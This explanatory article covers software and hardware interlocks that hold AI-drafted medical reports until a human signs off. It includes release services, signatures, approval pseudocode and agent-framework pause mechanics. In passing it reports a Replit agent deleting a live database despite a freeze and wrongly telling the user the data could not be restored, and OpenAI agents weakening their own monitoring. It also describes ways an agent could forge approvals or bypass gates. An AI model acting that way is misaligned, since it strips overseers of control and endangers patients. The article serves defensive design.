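# Hardware and process interlocks that hold AI-drafted reports for human sign-off

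## What finalising a report means and what a pause has to do

Many of the reports that hospitals, laboratories, police forces and auditors rely on now begin as text from an AI system. Finalisation is the step in which a named person approves this text, making it part of the official record that other people may act on. The reviewer is the person whose approval the organisation requires, and the sign-off is the reviewer's recorded decision to release one particular version of the report. A finished draft can be kept on hold until the sign-off, so that nobody can send it out. An interlock is a mechanism that makes early release impossible, not merely against the rules. The word comes from machinery, where an interlock keeps the motor from starting while a guard is open.

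The American College of Radiology has had written guidance on reporting since 1991, and some hospitals already give radiologists AI drafts to work from.

### One report from scan to release

A man arrives in an emergency department short of breath, and the physician orders a chest X-ray. Once the images are complete, the hospital's record system sends them to a server that runs the drafting AI. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system in use at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. The model took a median of three seconds per draft, and radiologists found the text in a template in their usual dictation software.

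Suppose the draft for this patient includes the sentence "No pneumothorax." (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and it can collapse the lung.) The report is in the **draft** state while the AI is writing it. Once the AI finishes, the report is **held** in the radiologist's worklist, where the emergency physician cannot see it. The radiologist, who is the reviewer, opens the images, notices a thin rim of air at the top of the left lung, corrects the sentence and signs. The report is now **signed**, and a record ties her name to the corrected version, but the emergency physician still cannot see it. Only a separate program, the release service, can turn a held draft into a final report. It checks that a sign-off exists for this version, files the report in the patient's record and sends it to the emergency physician, who is the recipient. The report is then **released**.

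A single button can trigger both signing and release, which may happen a fraction of a second apart. They are still worth separating because a check can go between them. Some dictation software also lets a radiologist withdraw a signature for a short time, two minutes in one department, and correct the text without an addendum (a supplement to an approved report).

Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose an architecture with the same separation. One layer runs the AI modules, a reporting workspace shows the draft to the radiologist, and a gateway exports the report to other hospital systems only after she has reviewed and signed it. The architecture is a design on paper, with no clinical results.

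The codes that hospital systems use among themselves are coarser than the four states. *Diagnostic Report Status*, from HL7, the organisation behind the common health-record exchange format FHIR, lists eleven statuses. "Final" applies to a report that is complete and verified by an authorised person. "Registered" applies when a report exists but nothing is available yet, and a companion specification, *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, allows that code while the radiologist is interpreting the images. The list has no code for a report that is signed but not yet sent. A half-written draft and a finished one on hold can therefore look the same from outside the department, and only the department's own software can enforce the difference.

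### Why release is the step that matters

A radiologist can fix a wrong sentence in a few seconds before the report is released, but afterwards that sentence may be all the recipient looks at. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported that Johns Hopkins researchers examined 7,438 imaging studies and found that clinicians had opened the report in 85.7% of cases and the images in 53.2%. Almost nobody had opened the images alone, so in about a third of cases clinicians read the report without looking at the images. An emergency physician who reads a mistaken "No pneumothorax" may therefore never see the rim of air on the image.

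Hospitals can correct a released report, and HL7 has codes for amended, corrected and withdrawn reports. But a new version does not undo what someone did based on the old one. The definition of "entered in error", the code for withdrawn reports, includes the warning that people may already have made real-world decisions based on them.

Corrections also don't always reach the people who need them. In laboratory medicine, the review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites an analysis in which laboratories had to correct only 0.01% of reported results. Staff are supposed to tell the responsible clinician about each change, but they had documented doing so in just 58% of cases. The true rate may be higher, since some clinicians may have been told in phone calls that nobody recorded.

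Even a first report may not reach the right team. HSSIB, which investigates patient-safety incidents in England, describes a 76-year-old woman whose chest X-ray report, completed 12 days after the scan, raised the possibility of lung cancer. The report went to the emergency department, which had ordered the X-ray. She had gone home days before, after treatment for a heart attack on another ward, and staff had to write separately to the cardiac team. A correction has to go through the same routes even later, to people who think they already have the answer.

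Professional bodies make the radiologist responsible for following up when a report changes. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, calls for any significant difference between a preliminary and a final report to reach the treating physician in a way that reasonably ensures receipt. It also calls on departments to archive preliminary reports, since clinical decisions may have depended on them. *Medical disciplinary jurisprudence in alleged malpractice in radiology*, a survey of ten years of Dutch cases, includes a radiologist who received a warning after complaints about a missed diagnosis and a failure to add an addendum or tell the referring physician once the mistake was known.

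Holding a report also causes delay. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues ran a silent trial in which software scanned the AI drafts for dangerous, unexpected pneumothoraxes. Its flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, while radiologists' calls to the clinical team came after a median of 24.5 minutes. Departments report urgent findings by telephone or in a preliminary report, and both bypass the hold on the final report. If a department holds final reports but sends out unsigned AI text labelled "preliminary", it is only releasing the text earlier.

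### The three jobs of a pause

A pause before release has to stop the report from going out, establish who approved its release, and give that person a real chance to find mistakes. These functions need different mechanisms, and success at one is no evidence of success at another.

Stopping release depends on access rights and software. An engineer can test it by trying to send an unsigned report and checking whether it arrives.

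Establishing who decided is an older concern. Under the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010), every report should name the radiologist who dictated it. Another radiologist may sign only when that colleague is unavailable, and the report should make the substitution clear. Yet both the Canadian and the American documents accept an electronic signature, or even a rubber stamp, if access to the device is secure. A stamp is therefore only as reliable as the control over who can use it, and it can be applied just as easily to a report that someone has altered.

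Cryptography offers something stronger, built from two parts. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A program computes a fixed-length string from the whole report, however long it is. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the string is 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing "no pneumothorax" to "small pneumothorax" gives a completely different one. The method is designed so that nobody can, in practice, construct a second text with the same hash.

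A private key is a very large secret number that one person or device keeps. It is mathematically related to a public key, which anyone may have, but working out the private key from the public one should take far more computation than anyone can do.

A digital signature uses both the hash and the private key. When the radiologist signs, her software computes the hash of the report and then uses her private key to compute a further value, the signature, from that hash. If $m$ is the report, $H$ the hash function, $k_{priv}$ her private key and $k_{pub}$ her public key, then

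$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{priv}, H(m)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{pub}, H(m), s) \in \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}.$$

The release service hashes the text it has actually received and runs the check with her public key. It needs no secret to do so. If someone has changed a comma since she signed, or if a different key produced the signature, the check fails and the report stays on hold. (An "electronic signature" is a looser term that also covers a typed name, a scanned scrawl or a click on a button while logged in.)

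A valid digital signature is strong evidence that a particular key signed this exact text. Somebody still has to make sure that the key belongs to the radiologist and that nobody else can use it, and even then the signature can't show whether she looked at the X-ray.

A mechanism can therefore block release and establish who decided perfectly, yet still fail to give the reviewer a real chance to find mistakes. Suppose the radiologist returns from a meeting to sixty held drafts and signs each after four seconds. The release service has blocked every unsigned report, and every signature verifies. But the small pneumothorax is reported as "No pneumothorax" under her name, and only the timestamps in the log distinguish her session from one in which she read carefully. This can happen even if she isn't lazy, because attention to a prompt wears off with repetition (habituation) and people tend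 to accept a machine's output over their own judgement (automation bias).

The Northwestern figures show how hard this failure is to see from outside. Radiologists there issued corrective addenda to 17 of 11,980 reports written with AI drafts, compared with 16 of 11,980 before drafts were introduced. Colleagues who scored a sample of 800 reports, without knowing which had started from a draft, found no difference in accuracy. These results offer some reassurance, but an addendum appears only when somebody later notices a mistake, and with so few addenda, a modest change in either direction would not show. The researchers also did not count how many faulty drafts the radiologists received, so the share they caught is unknown.

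### What AI drafting changes

Radiologists have long checked other people's drafts, mostly those of trainees. With AI, they have far more drafts to check. The Northwestern study drew on about 299,000 radiographs from a little over five months, and the same model could draft a report for any plain radiograph the hospitals took. Makers present AI drafting as an answer to rising demand. Aidoc (2026) pointed to lengthening waits for interpretation when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had given its chest X-ray drafting software a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not clearance for sale. In the same announcement, the company listed automation bias among the known risks of such tools.

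The drafts also read well, whether or not they are right. *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* compared AI and radiologist reports on spinal MRI scans in a blinded study. The radiologists' reports were better in quality, structure and clarity, but readers, especially non-specialists, sometimes mistook the AI's for human work. An AI draft may lack the clumsy sentences that can alert a supervisor when a trainee was unsure. In the Northwestern pneumothorax trial, the software missed 9 of the 33 cases it should have flagged. In eight of those nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the AI draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

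A radiologist who dictates a finding must first form a view of it, whereas one who approves a draft can read the sentence first and then look at the image for confirmation. How much time this saves varies considerably. Northwestern's radiologists took 160 seconds per study with drafts and 189 without, a gain of 15.5%, even though their edits to a typical chest draft amounted to about 31% of its words. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, the average fell only from 114 to 105 seconds, a difference that chance could explain, and one of the three radiologists was slower with the AI. Outside radiology, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes three physicians who changed only about 8% of the AI's text but noticed no significant saving because they had to verify all of it. At the other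 extreme, the press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) cites a 49% cut in reporting time from the company's pilot study, but timing alone doesn't show whether radiologists spent less time typing or less time looking at the images.

How good are the drafts? Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none of them to be at low risk of bias. The largest comparison they describe, on chest X-rays, had readers make 8,580 ratings of each kind of report:

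| Readers' verdict | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Missed a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Reported a finding that was not there | 11.3% | 9.7% |

Many of these ratings concern the same reports, so the small gaps deserve little weight. The gap was wider in an independent 2025 evaluation, according to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Participants judged drafts from an earlier Harrison.ai model clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. The company has since released two newer versions.

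If drafts are about this good, the reviewer's job is difficult because most drafts are fine and nothing marks the faulty ones. She would also lose useful findings by discounting every draft. In Harrison.ai's internal tests, the AI draft contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed.

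## What makes a pause an interlock

A reviewer can catch a mistake before release only if the report is held until she has checked it. Engineers who design factory machines have a similar problem. They must keep a machine from running while someone's hand is inside it, even if that person is tired or in a hurry.

### A guard and a warning sign

The international standard ISO 14119 (ISO, 2024) defines an interlocking device, or interlock, as a mechanical, electrical or other type of device whose purpose is "to prevent the operation of hazardous machine functions under specified conditions", usually for as long as a guard is open.

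A bakery's dough mixer may have a hinged steel cover, with a switch at the hinge that senses whether the cover is closed. The control system won't start the blades until it is, and stops them if a baker lifts the cover while they are turning. If the bakery replaced the switch with a sign that reads "Close cover before starting", the rule would be the same, but the blades would turn with the cover up whenever somebody forgot the rule.

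Reports have no equivalent of the stop command, because nobody can halt a report that a physician has already read. ISO also describes guards that lock shut, and specifies that closing and locking one does not by itself start the machine. Similarly, a sign-off permits a report's release but does not by itself release it.

Interlocks can fail because people get around them. ISO uses the term "defeat" for a reasonably foreseeable action, done by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses the device. The standard's examples of such objects include coins, adhesive tape, string and uncontrolled spare keys. In a reporting system, people can use a shared password or a forgotten export button the same way.

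### The same idea inside a computer

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out how the US Air Force might let people with different security clearances share one computer. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a user with a legitimate account who might write a program that switched off the security checks. An AI agent on a hospital's network is in a comparable position, even if nobody intends any harm, because it has a valid account and can often write and run code.

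The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a checkpoint that compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of permitted uses. Anderson gave three requirements for it:

- It must be tamper-proof, since checks that a user can alter are worthless.
- It must always run. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security system and need the same scrutiny.
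- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, did not meet these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checkpoint, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

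Anderson was also sceptical of break-in tests as proof of security. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but a failed one doesn't show whether the system is secure. Similarly, if an engineer sends an unsigned report as a test and it doesn't arrive, she has learned only about the route she tried.

Saltzer and Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among the eight design principles they listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to allow it. Suppose a release program keeps a list of reports to hold back, and a bug drops one of them from the list. The report goes out, and nobody notices because everything seems to be working. If the program instead keeps a list of reports it may send, the same bug leaves a report stuck, and somebody soon asks where it is. A mechanism fails closed if it keeps the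 report on hold when any part of the mechanism breaks or times out.

The other principle is "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and no single accident or deception is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes often work this way. For reports, the AI can be allowed to write and the reviewer to approve, so that neither can release an AI draft alone.

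### A test for report release

Together these ideas give a five-part test for any mechanism that is supposed to hold a report. Call the mechanism the gate.

1. The gate covers every exit. No route leads from the AI to a recipient without passing through it.
2. The AI cannot alter the gate, either directly or through its settings, its code or the accounts that control it.
3. Failure keeps the report on hold.
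4. Approval comes from outside the AI, in a form that the AI cannot produce for itself.
5. People can check the mechanism, because it is small and separate enough to inspect in full.

Engineers can check whether the gate covers every exit by drawing a diagram. They mark every program and account as a point and draw an arrow wherever one can pass text to another. Then they erase the gate. If any path still runs from the AI to a recipient, the gate has missed an exit. The diagram has to include backup jobs, test connections and the accounts that technicians use for repairs, since Saltzer and Schroeder wanted checks to apply during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It can't include every route, since a radiologist can still read a draft aloud over the telephone and access rules can't prevent that.

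The requirement that the AI cannot alter the gate matters in practice because current agents routinely edit software. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened an internal system for monitoring them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Like Anderson's scheme, a release gate depends on the computer reliably identifying its users. Some administrator will also always be able to change the gate. The test covers only whether the AI can get past it, so a hospital needs other controls against dishonest staff.

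### Five designs

#### An instruction in the AI's prompt

Suppose the drafting AI can file reports in the patient record, and the hospital's only precaution is a line in its prompt, the instructions it receives with each task: "Do not send a report until a radiologist has approved it." This design fails every part of the test. Because the AI still has permission to send, nothing outside the model stands between the draft and the emergency physician. Whether a report counts as approved also depends on the model's interpretation, and it might treat an old note reading "Dr Lee has reviewed this" as a sign-off. Engineers can run the model a thousand times and count its mistakes, but they have no short set of rules to inspect.

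In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent was under this kind of instruction, a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. SaaStr, the software community Lemkin founded, says the agent had received eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

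The warnings did not change what the agent could do. According to SaaStr's account, the agent had direct access to the live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was then using a single database for previews, testing and production (the version real customers use). The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He restored it by hand, but heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours of working time.

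When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an explanation that it had "panicked". A language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, and the agent's access rights are enough to explain the deletion, because nothing blocked the command, whatever led to it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is closest to an interlock, because an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, however it interprets its instructions. A planning mode gives the same protection only if it removes the agent's access as well as telling it not to act.

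#### A dialog in the AI's own application

In this design, the application shows the radiologist the draft with the prompt "Send this report?" and files it when she clicks. The program that requests her approval also has permission to send the report. If the AI can run code inside that program, it can call the sending function directly or record a click that nobody made. The patient record system receives the report from the same application and account either way, so it can't distinguish a report she approved from one she didn't.

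Many drafting models have no such powers. They receive an image and return text, and ordinary software handles the report from there. A dialog is a better barrier against such a model, but the hospital then has to trust the whole application, including its export menu, automatic retries and future updates. Anderson found the same problem with GCOS, where the part that did the checking was too large to verify. The code also determines what happens if the radiologist is called away. The application holds the report if the dialog stays open, but sends it if the dialog times out and treats no response as approval.

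#### A status field in the report system

The draft might instead carry the status "preliminary" until the radiologist changes it to "final", with other programs expected to show only final reports. This label holds the draft back only if access rights prevent the AI's account from changing it and every program that forwards or displays reports enforces it. If one ward viewer displays reports regardless of status, ward staff can read the draft before the radiologist signs it.

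The filter's exact wording also matters if an error leaves the status blank. A viewer with the rule "hide preliminary reports" will show the report, while one with the rule "show only final reports" will keep it hidden. If a hospital had strict rights and a correct filter in every program, the field would be part of an interlock. But the rights and filters, not the field itself, would hold back unsigned reports, and engineers would have to check them again each time somebody connected a new program.

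#### A separate release service with its own credentials

The release service does all the checking for sign-off. The AI's account can write drafts to a holding area but has no permission to write to the patient record. Only the release service has the password or key needed to do that. Even if the AI ignores its instructions, it can only produce a held draft. If the service crashes, no reports go out.

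This is the first design that can pass the whole test by itself. It is a process-level interlock, which means software and access rights enforce it and the drafting AI can change neither. It passes only if engineers have closed the other routes, kept the AI away from the service's settings and kept the service small. The sign-off must also be out of the AI's reach. Some agents operate a computer by moving the pointer and clicking. If the radiologist leaves her session open and such an agent can use her desktop, it can click "Sign", and the service will accept the sign-off.

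#### A key held in a physical device

A signing device prevents an agent from using a radiologist's open session to sign a report on its own. Her private key stays inside the device, which signs only after somebody touches it. An agent controlling her computer can therefore request a signature but can't supply the touch. Together with a release service that requires this signature, the device forms a hardware-level interlock, meaning that only a person's action on a physical device can satisfy its condition.

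ISO describes a "personnel key" that a factory worker removes from a lock and keeps with her so that a machine cannot start unexpectedly. The key protects her because the machine's controls depend on the lock. Similarly, a signing device needs a release service to check its signatures, because unsigned reports can go out as easily as signed ones if nothing requires a signature.

The table compares the designs for an AI agent that can run code and use other programs.

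| Design | Covers every exit | AI cannot alter it | Failure keeps the hold | Approval from outside the AI | People can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dialog in the AI's application | No | No | Depends on the code | Not reliably | Rarely |
| Status field | Only if every program obeys it | Only if the AI's account cannot write to it | Only if a blank status blocks release | Only with strict access rights | With difficulty |
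| Separate release service | Yes, once other routes are closed | Yes, with separate administration | Yes, if it fails closed | Yes, if the AI cannot use the reviewer's session | Yes, if it is small |
| Physical key with a release service | Same as the service | Same as the service | Same as the service | Yes, even if the AI controls her computer | Yes, but the device needs checking too |
| Physical key alone | No | No gate to alter | No | Yes, but nothing requires it | Only the device |

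A release service is a true interlock because the AI lacks the means to send the report itself. A status field doesn't qualify, since it holds the report only if programs and people follow a convention.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited moved interlocks on its Therac-25 radiotherapy machine from hardware into software, and patients died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history, including six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 that involved massive overdoses.

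The Therac-25 could treat shallow tissue with electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into position for each treatment. A full-strength beam without the filter was extremely dangerous, so machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to confirm that the turntable was in the right place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL gave many of these jobs to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware.

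On 21 March 1986, a radiotherapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. With unlucky timing, the software could leave data entry before registering every change on the screen, yet the display showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. The screen showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. Such pauses were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed "P" for "proceed". The patient received a second shock and died five months later. Simulations afterwards gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when his doctors had prescribed 180.

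The Therac-20 had the same programming error that killed people on the Therac-25, but its independent circuits kept the beam from turning on in the faulty state, so the error was only a nuisance. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started to use it. He traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing treatment data.

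The Therac-25 would have done badly on the test for report release. The same software set up the treatment and checked it, so a single fault could affect both the setup and the check. Many malfunctions only paused the treatment, and the operator could resume it with one key up to five times in a row. Canadian regulators asked AECL to make certain faults end the treatment, but the company instead reduced the limit from five to three. A consultant had also recommended a separate device to confirm the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time. No one had examined the software properly either. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$ without justification. AECL added hardware safeguards as part of the 1987 recall.

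Leveson and Turner warn against blaming accidents like these on a single cause. They also criticise poor software engineering and AECL's failure to follow up early reports of injuries, so the case doesn't prove that software can never be an interlock. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients because they worked independently of the program that failed. A release service that runs on its own machine, under its own account, has much of that independence, while a dialog in the AI's application has very little.

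### Whether hardware is always stronger

People often cite the Therac-25 as an argument for hardware interlocks, and hardware does have a clear advantage for report release, since no program can press a physical button. But a device protects only the route it guards. A hospital might give every radiologist a signing device and set up its release service to accept nothing else. If engineers testing the AI two years earlier had given its server a direct connection to the patient record, and nobody had removed it, AI text could still reach the record without a signature. The hospital would then have no interlock, even though every signing device worked as its maker promised.

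Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. They mention an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief must at least damage the cabinet, and the owner will see it. Computer break-ins seldom leave such evidence, since a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the traces. An unsigned report that arrived through a forgotten connection may look like all the others in the patient's file.

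Hardware can also depend on software. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. A signing device likewise depends on the program that verifies its signatures, which can have bugs. People can also get around hardware by simple means. A spare signing device in a shared drawer is much like the uncontrolled spare keys on ISO's list.

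A hospital that wants an interlock should first remove write access to the patient record from every account except the release service's. Signing devices are worth buying after that, when an AI can release its own draft only by impersonating the reviewer.

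## How software holds a report until someone signs

Once the release service is the only program that can write to the patient record, engineers have to define when it may do so. The AI submits a draft, and the system stores the text with its hash, marks the report as held and sends a request to a named reviewer. The system records the reviewer's decision for one exact version of the text. The release service then checks who signed, whether that person had the authority to sign, whether the text has changed and whether the approval has expired.

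### The hold-and-release algorithm

In this sketch, "stop" means that the program ends without sending anything.

```
submit(study, text, reviewer)         # the AI's account may call this
    save a new report: study, text, reviewer,
        hash(study, text), state = HELD
    put the report on the reviewer's worklist

edit(report, new_text)                # the AI or the reviewer
    if state is not HELD or SIGNED: stop
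    save new_text and its new hash
    cancel any approval; state = HELD

approve(report, hash_seen)            # a reviewer's account only
    if state is not HELD: stop
    save approval: user, hash_seen,
        expiry = now + 10 minutes, used = NO
    state = SIGNED

release(report)                       # the release service only
    begin transaction
        if state is not SIGNED: stop
        if approval.user is not the named reviewer: stop
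        if approval.user may not sign this kind of report: stop
        if hash(study, text) differs from approval.hash_seen: stop
        if approval.used: stop
        if now is past approval.expiry: state = HELD; stop
        approval.used = YES; state = RELEASED
        put the report in the outbox
    commit transaction
```

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. If the power fails halfway through `release`, the report remains signed and the approval remains unused, so the service can try again after the restart. A second program sends each message in the outbox and retries until the patient record system acknowledges it. Each message carries the report's number so that the record system can discard duplicates.

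The hash covers the study number as well as the text. Many normal chest reports have identical wording, and a hash of the text alone would stay the same if a software fault attached the text to another patient's X-ray. The value `hash_seen` comes from the reviewer's screen and identifies the version she opened, but it does not show whether the screen displayed that version correctly.

### The faults these rules prevent

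Separate accounts for drafting, approving and releasing keep one faulty program from completing all three steps. The accounts also need separate database permissions. If the AI's account can write to the table of approvals, it can add a row with the radiologist's name, and the release service will accept it as a valid approval. The AI can easily end up with this access when a developer gives several programs the same database password, even if they run on different machines.

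The hold also has to survive a restart. A radiologist may take hours to reach a report, and in that time the server may crash or restart for an update. A program that keeps the draft only in memory will lose it, and a replacement draft may have different wording. If the program saves the text and its state in a database, it will find the same report still on hold when it restarts.

An approval has to lapse when the text changes. Suppose the radiologist corrects "No pneumothorax" to "Small left pneumothorax" and approves the report. Then an older scan arrives from another hospital, and the AI rewrites the paragraph, repeating its original mistake. The `edit` function cancels her approval. If the new text had reached the database by some other route, its hash would not match that of the text she approved, and `release` would stop. Even an added space changes the hash, so any program that tidies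 the formatting has to run before she reads the report.

The hash can't detect changes outside the report, such as new images or the loss of the reviewer's signing rights. A short expiry and a fresh check of her signing rights reduce the risk of missing such changes.

Each approval also works only once. Suppose the hospital withdraws a report because the X-ray belonged to another patient. Weeks later, a technician clearing a queue of stuck messages resets a batch of old reports to "signed", including this one. The reviewer, text and hash all still match, and the technician might extend the expiry dates too, but the software won't release the report again because its approval is marked "used".

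These checks don't affect text that leaves by another route. A reporting system may have a print button, a PDF export, a patient portal, a feed to family doctors and a search index, and notifications to the reviewer's phone may include the first lines of the draft. Each of these has to use only released reports or have access rights as strict as those on the held draft. Copying is harder to control. A physician who can open a held draft can paste it into a progress note, where nothing marks it as unreviewed. Hospitals can limit who may open held drafts and put a warning in the text so that it gets copied too. Engineers can check for leaks by putting an invented phrase in a held test report and searching every connected system for it the next day.

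### Pausing and resuming an AI agent

Common frameworks for AI agents include a way to pause a run and wait for an answer, so developers don't have to write their own. In LangGraph, a developer lays out the agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes. A node can call a function named `interrupt`, which saves the state of the run and suspends it. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the run then waits indefinitely. It continues when a program supplies an answer with the same thread ID, the label that identifies the saved run. The saved state survives a restart only if the developer has connected persistent storage, such as a database.

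A resumed run restarts the node from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If one node both writes the report and asks for approval, the AI will rewrite the report after the radiologist has approved it, and the new version may differ from the approved one. LangChain advises developers to put actions with lasting effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. A release service that compares hashes would also detect the change.

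A ready-made approval component for LangChain agents lets developers attach a condition so that the agent asks for approval only in some cases. The component checks the condition again when the run resumes. LangChain warns that if the condition has become false by then, the component ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose the agent needs approval only while a report is marked "unread", and opening the report clears the mark. If the radiologist opens the report and rejects it, the agent sends it anyway. LangChain tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

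OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, describes a similar pause. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the run stops before using it and returns a list of pending requests. The application can save the whole run as text, shut down, and load it again once someone has decided. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that a paused run may have no final output, so the calling program has to check for pending requests before it treats the work as finished.

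The kit also offers an "always approve" setting, which covers every later use of the same tool in that run and stays on after the run is saved and reloaded. If one run handled sixty reports, a radiologist who chose this setting for the first would also approve the other fifty-nine before reading them. A release service with single-use approvals would still hold those fifty-nine.

Both frameworks suspend the agent's program and resume it with whatever answer the application passes in. OpenAI's sample program displays "Do you approve?" in a terminal and accepts a "y" from whoever is at the keyboard. The application has to establish who answered, whether that person may sign and which text they approved. LangChain's guidance for approvals made in an outside system fits a release service well. Under that guidance, the developer treats the resumed run as a sign that the person has returned, then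 looks up the decision in the outside system. A changed request needs a new approval job.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many AI applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, to connect to outside tools such as databases and record systems. The application that runs the AI is the client, and the program that provides the tools is the server. MCP does not require human approval before an AI uses a tool that files a report.

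In technical standards, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation that implementers may set aside. *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to refuse a tool call and that applications "SHOULD" show confirmation prompts. The protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) quotes a stricter requirement from the November 2025 version that applications "MUST obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". That version also stated that the protocol itself could not enforce this.

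The July 2026 version does set binding rules for how a server pauses to ask a question. Servers used to send the question to the client while the original call stayed open. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the server now ends the call with the result "input required" and a list of questions. The client collects the answers and makes the same call again. It may also have to return `requestState`, a string containing whatever the server needs to continue. Nothing has to stay open while a person thinks, and a different copy of the server can handle the second call.

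This string passes through a client that the server doesn't control. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete three files. The string records that the request is at step 1, before the user has confirmed it. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and substitutes a different file, which the server then deletes as if the user had confirmed.

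Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker had written it. If the string affects authorisation, the server must protect it against tampering and reject it if it fails the tampering check. The server should also include in the string the user's identity, a short expiry and a hash of the original request's important details. These measures don't guarantee that a string is used only once, so a server that needs this guarantee must record which strings it has accepted.

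*Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent asks to run a destructive database script. The server's string contains the names of the database cluster and the script, along with the time of issue. A cryptographic code made with a secret key protects these values, and the string expires after five minutes. The server refuses the second call if somebody has altered the string or if the call names a different script. But the string doesn't contain a hash of the script's contents, so those checks would still pass if someone edited the file and kept the name. The equivalent mistake with a report would be to approve "report 4471" and then release its current text, even if that text had changed since the approval.

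Even a perfectly protected string doesn't prove that a person answered. The client may gather the requested information from the user "or other sources", and the server receives only the word "accept" with some data, both of which an AI that controls the client could produce. Hospitals that connect a drafting AI through MCP should therefore keep the sign-off in the release service, where the radiologist logs in with her own account, and use MCP only to submit drafts and check their status.

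Requests and reminders to the reviewer also need their own channel, because a server may ask the user a question only while it is handling a call from the client (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It can't use this mechanism to send a reminder an hour later if nobody has answered.

Some companies sell a gateway that sits between AI agents and their tools. *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes one from the software company TrueFoundry that can hold a matching tool call and create an approval request outside the agent. The gateway covers only calls that pass through it, so an agent with its own password for the patient record could bypass it.

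### When nobody answers

Reviewers go off shift, miss notifications and fall behind. The system can respond in four ways.

| Response | What happens to the report | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on hold | It waits until somebody decides | Treatment is late, and nobody may notice |
| Escalate | It stays on hold while the system asks another reviewer | The second person may be just as busy |
| Expire | The request closes, and someone must start a new one | The report can disappear from every worklist |
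| Release automatically | It goes out unsigned | Nobody has checked it |

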